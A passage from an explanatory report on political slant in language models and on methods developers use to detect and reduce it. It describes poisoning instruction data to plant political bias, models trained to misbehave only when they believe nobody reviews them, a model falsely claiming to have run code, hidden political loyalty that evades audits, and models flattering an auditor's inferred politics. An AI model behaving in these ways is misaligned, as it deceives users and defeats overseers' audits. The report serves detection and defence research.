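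The remaining possible explanations are the weights and the hidden instructions, perhaps together. The Decoder suggests that Grok still leaned left in the *Post*'s test because xAI trained it on much the same data as its competitors, or on their outputs. This is a reasonable guess about pretraining. It is consistent with a left-leaning base model that was later changed on issues such as migration, but also with a model that gets different instructions for different kinds of request.

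xAI could settle much of this in a day by running the same questions on Grok 4.7 with and without the hidden text, and on copies saved before and after fine-tuning. Without such access, outsiders can describe Grok's slant but can't measure how much of it fine-tuning caused.

### Effects on readers

A slant matters more if it changes what people think. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether it does in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. After American voters discussed a policy issue with a model, their attitudes had moved toward the model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points, an effect at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising.

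That average combines two kinds of conversation. In some, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side, and this moved attitudes by more than 10 points compared with conversations without the instruction. In the others, the models conversed naturally, and the researchers detected no effect. The result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

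People who followed the news or were interested in politics were no harder to persuade than others, but respondents changed their opinions less when the model argued against their own party. A partisan chatbot might therefore strengthen its own side's opinions more than it persuades the other side.

The results suggest that the mild slant of an ordinary chatbot has little effect in a single conversation, while a model instructed to persuade can have a large one. A model fine-tuned on partisan commentary could resemble either. One that had only picked up a few loaded words would probably be like the ordinary chatbot. A model like Bowen and colleagues' GPT-4, which attacked Biden in almost every answer, would be much closer to the one instructed to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues steered their models with prompts, so this comparison is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with fine-tuned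 models.

Slant can also reach people through text they write with a chatbot's help. Bruinsma and colleagues cite two experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted users' attitudes, sometimes without the users noticing. In their own audit, 97 to 99 percent of the texts argued against a proposition when the request told the models to, but when the request was neutral, the user got whichever side the model tended to supply.

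Estimates of how many people are exposed vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Some evidence suggests that people don't want a partisan assistant. Schaul reports that in the study behind the *Post*'s questions, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party.

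### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Donald Trump's 2025 executive order requires AI models sold to US federal agencies to be accurate and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as quoted by Schaul.

To enforce such a requirement, an agency needs a test, a neutral point and a limit on how far a model may depart from it. The choice of test could determine whether a model passes. OpenAI's models would look acceptable on Swedish writing tasks and badly biased on the *Post*'s questions. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in most races when it could search, but refused in most when it was given the candidates' names and could not search.

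An agency would learn most by testing the exact product it plans to buy, with the same instructions, search settings and kinds of request that its staff will use. It would have to repeat the test after every update. A benefits office that wants help with letters should check whether a letter about a Republican governor's programme reads differently from one about a Democrat's, but it has little reason to ask the model whom to vote for.

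## Finding and reducing slant that training has introduced

A developer, unlike an outside auditor, has the training data and can keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The developer can remove slanted examples before training, or measure the slant afterwards and try to reduce it with further training. Some of the published methods work fairly well, but researchers have tried few of them on a model that had learned from partisan text.

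### Filtering the data before training

Yan and colleagues placed 520 biased instruction-response pairs about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion in Alpaca training sets, then tested a filter on those sets. ChatGPT rated the quality of every pair in the sets, and the researchers dropped those rated below a threshold.

The filter could catch biased pairs without checking for political content because the training set left out the instruction that had led text-davinci-003 to slant its answers. Without that instruction, an attack on Biden is a poor answer to an ordinary request about his health care plan, and ChatGPT is likely to give it a low rating.

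Filtering reduced the hostile pairs about Biden from 1 percent of the training set to 0.15 percent, or about 14 pairs, and Yan and colleagues count this as a successful defence. But pairs praising Biden made up 1.14 percent of the filtered set, a slightly larger share than before.

The table covers all six kinds of biased pair. GPT-4 rated the quality of text-davinci-003's answers to the test requests on a scale from 1 to 10, and the second column shows how far that rating fell when text-davinci-003 received the biasing instruction.

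| Direction of the bias | Fall in answer quality | Biased share after filtering | Biased pairs left, out of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 2.4 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Against Biden | 2.1 | 0.15% | 14 |
| For OpenAI | 1.1 | 0.13% | 12 |
| Against abortion | 0.8 | 0.70% | 64 |
| For Biden | 0.6 | 1.14% | 106 |
| For abortion | 0.6 | 0.90% | 83 |

In general, the less the bias harmed the answers, the more biased pairs passed the filter. Praise for Biden did little harm because 86.5 percent of text-davinci-003's ordinary answers about Biden were already positive, and a slightly warmer answer still looks like a good one. About 20 percent of the pairs praising Biden passed, close to the 18 percent for the whole set.

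The filter also removed more than four-fifths of the training set, cutting it from 52,002 pairs to about 9,200. This may be tolerable for general training, because a chat model can learn a good deal from a small set of good examples, but losing the same share would be a serious loss for a company with only 5,000 documents of its own. A quality filter also would not correct an accidental imbalance among well-written news articles.

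### Adding other answers on the same subject

A developer can also leave the biased examples in and dilute them with ordinary ones. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 260 hostile pairs about Biden and varied the number of ordinary answers about him that they added. With none added, 44.5 percent of the model's answers about Biden were negative. The share fell to 29 percent with 130 ordinary answers, 21.5 percent with 260, and 13 percent with 520.

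With two ordinary answers for every hostile one, the model was still more negative than the original Alpaca. The benefit was also levelling off, as going from 390 added answers to 520 lowered the negative share by only 1.5 points, or three answers out of 200.

The added answers came from text-davinci-003 without the biasing instruction. That model was mostly positive about Biden, so the answers were probably not balanced. Adding them may have replaced some of the hostility with praise, which can't be seen in a count of negative answers. A developer who wants an even-handed model should also track positive answers.

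Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can cover the popular programming languages in this way, but not every controversial subject. Covering just the 535 members of Congress, at 520 answers each, would take 278,200 answers, more than five times the size of the Alpaca set. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a fair answer about each member.

Dilution makes most sense when a developer knows where its data is lopsided. A news company that finds 240 right-leaning and 60 left-leaning articles on immigration can add 180 left-leaning articles or drop 180 right-leaning ones.

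### Asking the model to avoid bias

The easiest way to try to reduce a slant that a model has already learned is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yan and colleagues added a sentence to each request telling the model to answer accurately and avoid any potential bias. It had almost no effect on the slant of Alpaca 7B. In the version of GPT-3.5 that they had steered against Biden, it cut negative answers from 29 to 12 percent, which removed about 60 percent of the negativity that steering had added.

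The difference probably reflects how well the two models follow instructions, so a current model might do even better. But the slant remains in the weights and returns if someone uses the model without the instruction. Prompts can also have side effects. The even-handedness prompt that Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 made its tone more consistent but its answers less helpful, and the average of the two scores hardly changed.

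### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to try to improve tone and helpfulness together. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote about 1,000 requests of two kinds.

Half of the requests were open, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a subtly left-leaning answer and a subtly right-leaning one. During training, a judge model placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning example) to 5 (like the right-leaning one) and also rated how substantive it was. The reward was

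points for balance × points for substance

The reward was a balance score multiplied by a substance score. An answer in the middle of the scale got 4 points for balance, a somewhat slanted one 2, and a strongly slanted one 1. An answer with real analysis and a conclusion got 3 points for substance, a noncommittal one 1, and a list of facts without analysis 0. A balanced, substantive answer received 12. A balanced but evasive one received only 4, less than the 6 for a substantive answer with a mild slant, so evasion was a poor way for the model to earn reward.

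The other half were requests to assess how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person was. The reward ranged from -4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct, well-supported answer, whichever side the request favoured.

The researchers trained only Qwen3-14B and compared it with seven leading models without this training. Qwen3-14B's score for consistent tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent.

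Training raised the model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test from 82 to 98 percent. This is better evidence that the model helps both sides equally than the helpfulness score, which is only an average, because the test compares the two answers in each pair.

Tone improved by about 41 points when GPT-5.5 was the judge and by about 25 when DeepSeek V4 Pro was. Both judges used the same list of 38 techniques that had guided the training judge, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the listed techniques. But the model also improved on requests worded quite differently from the training ones, such as requests for evidence or for a paragraph.

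The training also moved the model's policy preferences from -8.1 to -5.0 on a scale that places Biden at -9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. The model also inherits any imbalance in Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning examples, because they define what the judge treats as balanced.

The training rewards the model for reaching a verdict on political topics. Whether that is a drawback is a matter of taste, but OpenAI's test counts a model's own political opinions as a fault. The trained model also never refused a request in Anthropic's test, so it will presumably write one-sided attacks for anyone on either side who asks. Phan and colleagues say that the training preserves helpfulness, but their evidence comes from political requests, and the training may have made the model worse in other areas,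 such as mathematics.

For a developer trying to remove a slant, it matters more that Qwen3-14B had not been fine-tuned on partisan commentary. Researchers could test whether consistency training would undo such a slant by first steering the model against one politician, then training it once with that politician among the topics and once without. If the training worked only when the politician was included, it would have the same weakness as adding ordinary answers.

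### Bringing out a suspected behaviour

All these remedies are easier to use when the developer knows what to look for. A slanted model may look normal in every test because the slant appears only in a situation that nobody thought to test.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already shows that behaviour in some contexts. They fine-tune the model on a fixed set of 200 to 450 examples that openly display the suspected behaviour. They let training change only a random subset of the weights, usually 3 to 25 percent of those in a LoRA. The model learns nothing if training can change too few weights, and every model learns the behaviour if it can change too many.

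A judge model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new questions. The researchers divide this score by the model's score when training can change all the LoRA weights. A model that scores 32 with 5 percent of the weights and 50 with all of them has a ratio of 32/50, or 0.64. The researchers compare this ratio with those for other models or behaviours, and an unusually high ratio suggests that the model had the behaviour before this training.

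In the most controlled test, Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied nobody would review the answers. One endorsed users' faulty arguments, for example, and another left out obvious risks. Ten existing techniques for exposing hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The new method, with 5 percent of the weights, distinguished all five. Without a control model, it identified the right behaviour from a list of five for four of the five models.

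The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes writes as if it had run code when it has not, and the ratio for this behaviour was 0.64 at 5 percent of the weights. The ratio was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in the model.

The test closest to politics involved a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The method distinguished this model and six others from a public collection from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour, and for this model they argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. The researchers had chosen the seven models partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the method might do less well on models chosen at random.

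Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. In politics, false alarms could come from slant a model had before fine-tuning. The ordinary Alpaca, for example, was already fairly negative about Trump, so it might learn hostility to him quickly even if no one had steered it. Running the same test on the copy from before fine-tuning should show whether the slant was already there.

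The method doesn't require a developer to reproduce the situation that brings out the slant, but the developer would have to choose in advance which politicians to check and prepare hostile answers about each one. Nobody has tried this yet.

### Searching for biases that the reasoning leaves out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose candidate biases, so researchers don't need to suspect a particular one beforehand. The method looks for biases that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in the reasoning it writes before answering. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. In its reasoning, the model treated the income as a sign of possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the same income strong when it described him as African American.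 It didn't cite race as a reason in either case.

To start the search, a language model reads 30 sample applications and lists features that might influence a decision, such as religion or a formal tone. The next step produces two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less of it or its opposite. The model under test decides on both, and the researchers count the pairs in which the decision changes. They discard a feature if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30 percent of those pairs.

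Suppose that the model approves only the formal version in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the casual version in 30, giving formal applicants a 3-percentage-point advantage. The test statistic is (60 - 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10. If tone made no difference, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be about 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of bias. But if the search covers 50 features, some will look important by chance, so the researchers divide the usual limit of 0.05 by 50. Because 0.0016 is above the new limit of 0.001, they don't report tone as a bias.

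Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models making decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Some were sex and race biases that earlier researchers had found by hand, and others were new, such as a preference for formal writing.

To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain features, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated in its reasoning. All 80 cases contained a planted bias, so the test doesn't show how often the search would report bias in an unbiased model.

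The confidence intervals for 17 of the paper's 52 biases include zero, but these biases aren't necessarily false alarms. The paper seems to calculate the intervals as if the two versions of an application were unrelated samples, which makes the intervals wider than they need to be for matched pairs. False alarms are more likely to come from rewritten applications that differ in more than the intended feature. A quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate features for this reason, and some faulty ones may still have passed.

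The paper's political test was small and did not involve a planted slant. Telling a model to answer as a Republican changed its answers 1.6 to 3 times as much as telling it to answer as a Democrat, which suggests that its default answers were closer to the Democratic ones.

A developer could adapt the method by swapping politicians' names in requests and scoring the sentiment of the answers instead of counting approvals. It would still find only slant involving names that the proposing model generates. That model might well generate a president's name, but it is unlikely to generate the name of a former mayor who appears in 25 of the developer's documents. The developer can add such names by hand if it knows its data well enough.

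### Records, data checks and before-and-after tests

Two findings show why a developer should not depend on a single safeguard. Draganov and colleagues found that training data can pass on a preference for a political figure without naming that figure. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits often miss a model's narrow, hidden loyalty to a politician.

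Once a developer has found a problem, it can use records of where each example came from to remove everything from one source and retrain. The records can't show whether an example is slanted, and an honest supplier may deliver one-sided text. They are easy to keep but may be impossible to reconstruct after a dataset has been merged and cleaned several times.

A developer can find a problem by checking the data before paying for training. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random examples from each of several training sets by how concerning they were. Where 12.5 percent of the examples were biased, five of the seven that received the highest rating were biased. The figure was three of five where 6.25 percent were biased, and one of three where about 3 percent were.

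Those counts are tiny, but far better than random selection would give. The biased examples were also extreme, so ordinary partisan commentary would probably be harder to spot.

A developer should check the whole training set where it can. If only 0.5 percent of the examples are hostile, as in the most diluted training sets that Bowen and colleagues used, a random sample of 100 will contain no hostile examples about 61 percent of the time. Rating examples one by one also misses an imbalance among accurate articles, which the developer can find only by counting how many come from each side on each topic.

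Before-and-after tests measure how the model answers, which is the result that matters, and they work however the slant got in. Screening for a large effect takes few questions. Yan and colleagues' 26 hostile pairs made 26 percent of Alpaca's answers about Biden negative, and with a shift of that size, 20 questions would produce at least one negative answer more than 99 percent of the time. Asking 20 questions about each member of Congress would take 10,700 answers from each copy of the model. Some politicians' scores would change by chance, so the developer should retest any politician whose score changed, using more questions.

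The tests should also vary who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* collected 30,990 answers from six models. All six leaned left when the questioner gave no political identity. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved right of centre. Fine-tuning could change how much a model adapts to its users, and testers who use only one kind of questioner could miss that change or mistake it for a change in the model's politics.

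A developer that can use only one of these safeguards should choose the before-and-after test, with a control copy fine-tuned without the suspect text. Of the three, only this test could have revealed both the hostility to Biden and a preference never mentioned in the data. It will still miss a slant that appears only in situations it doesn't cover, which is a good reason to check the data as well. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where the data came from, checks of the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.
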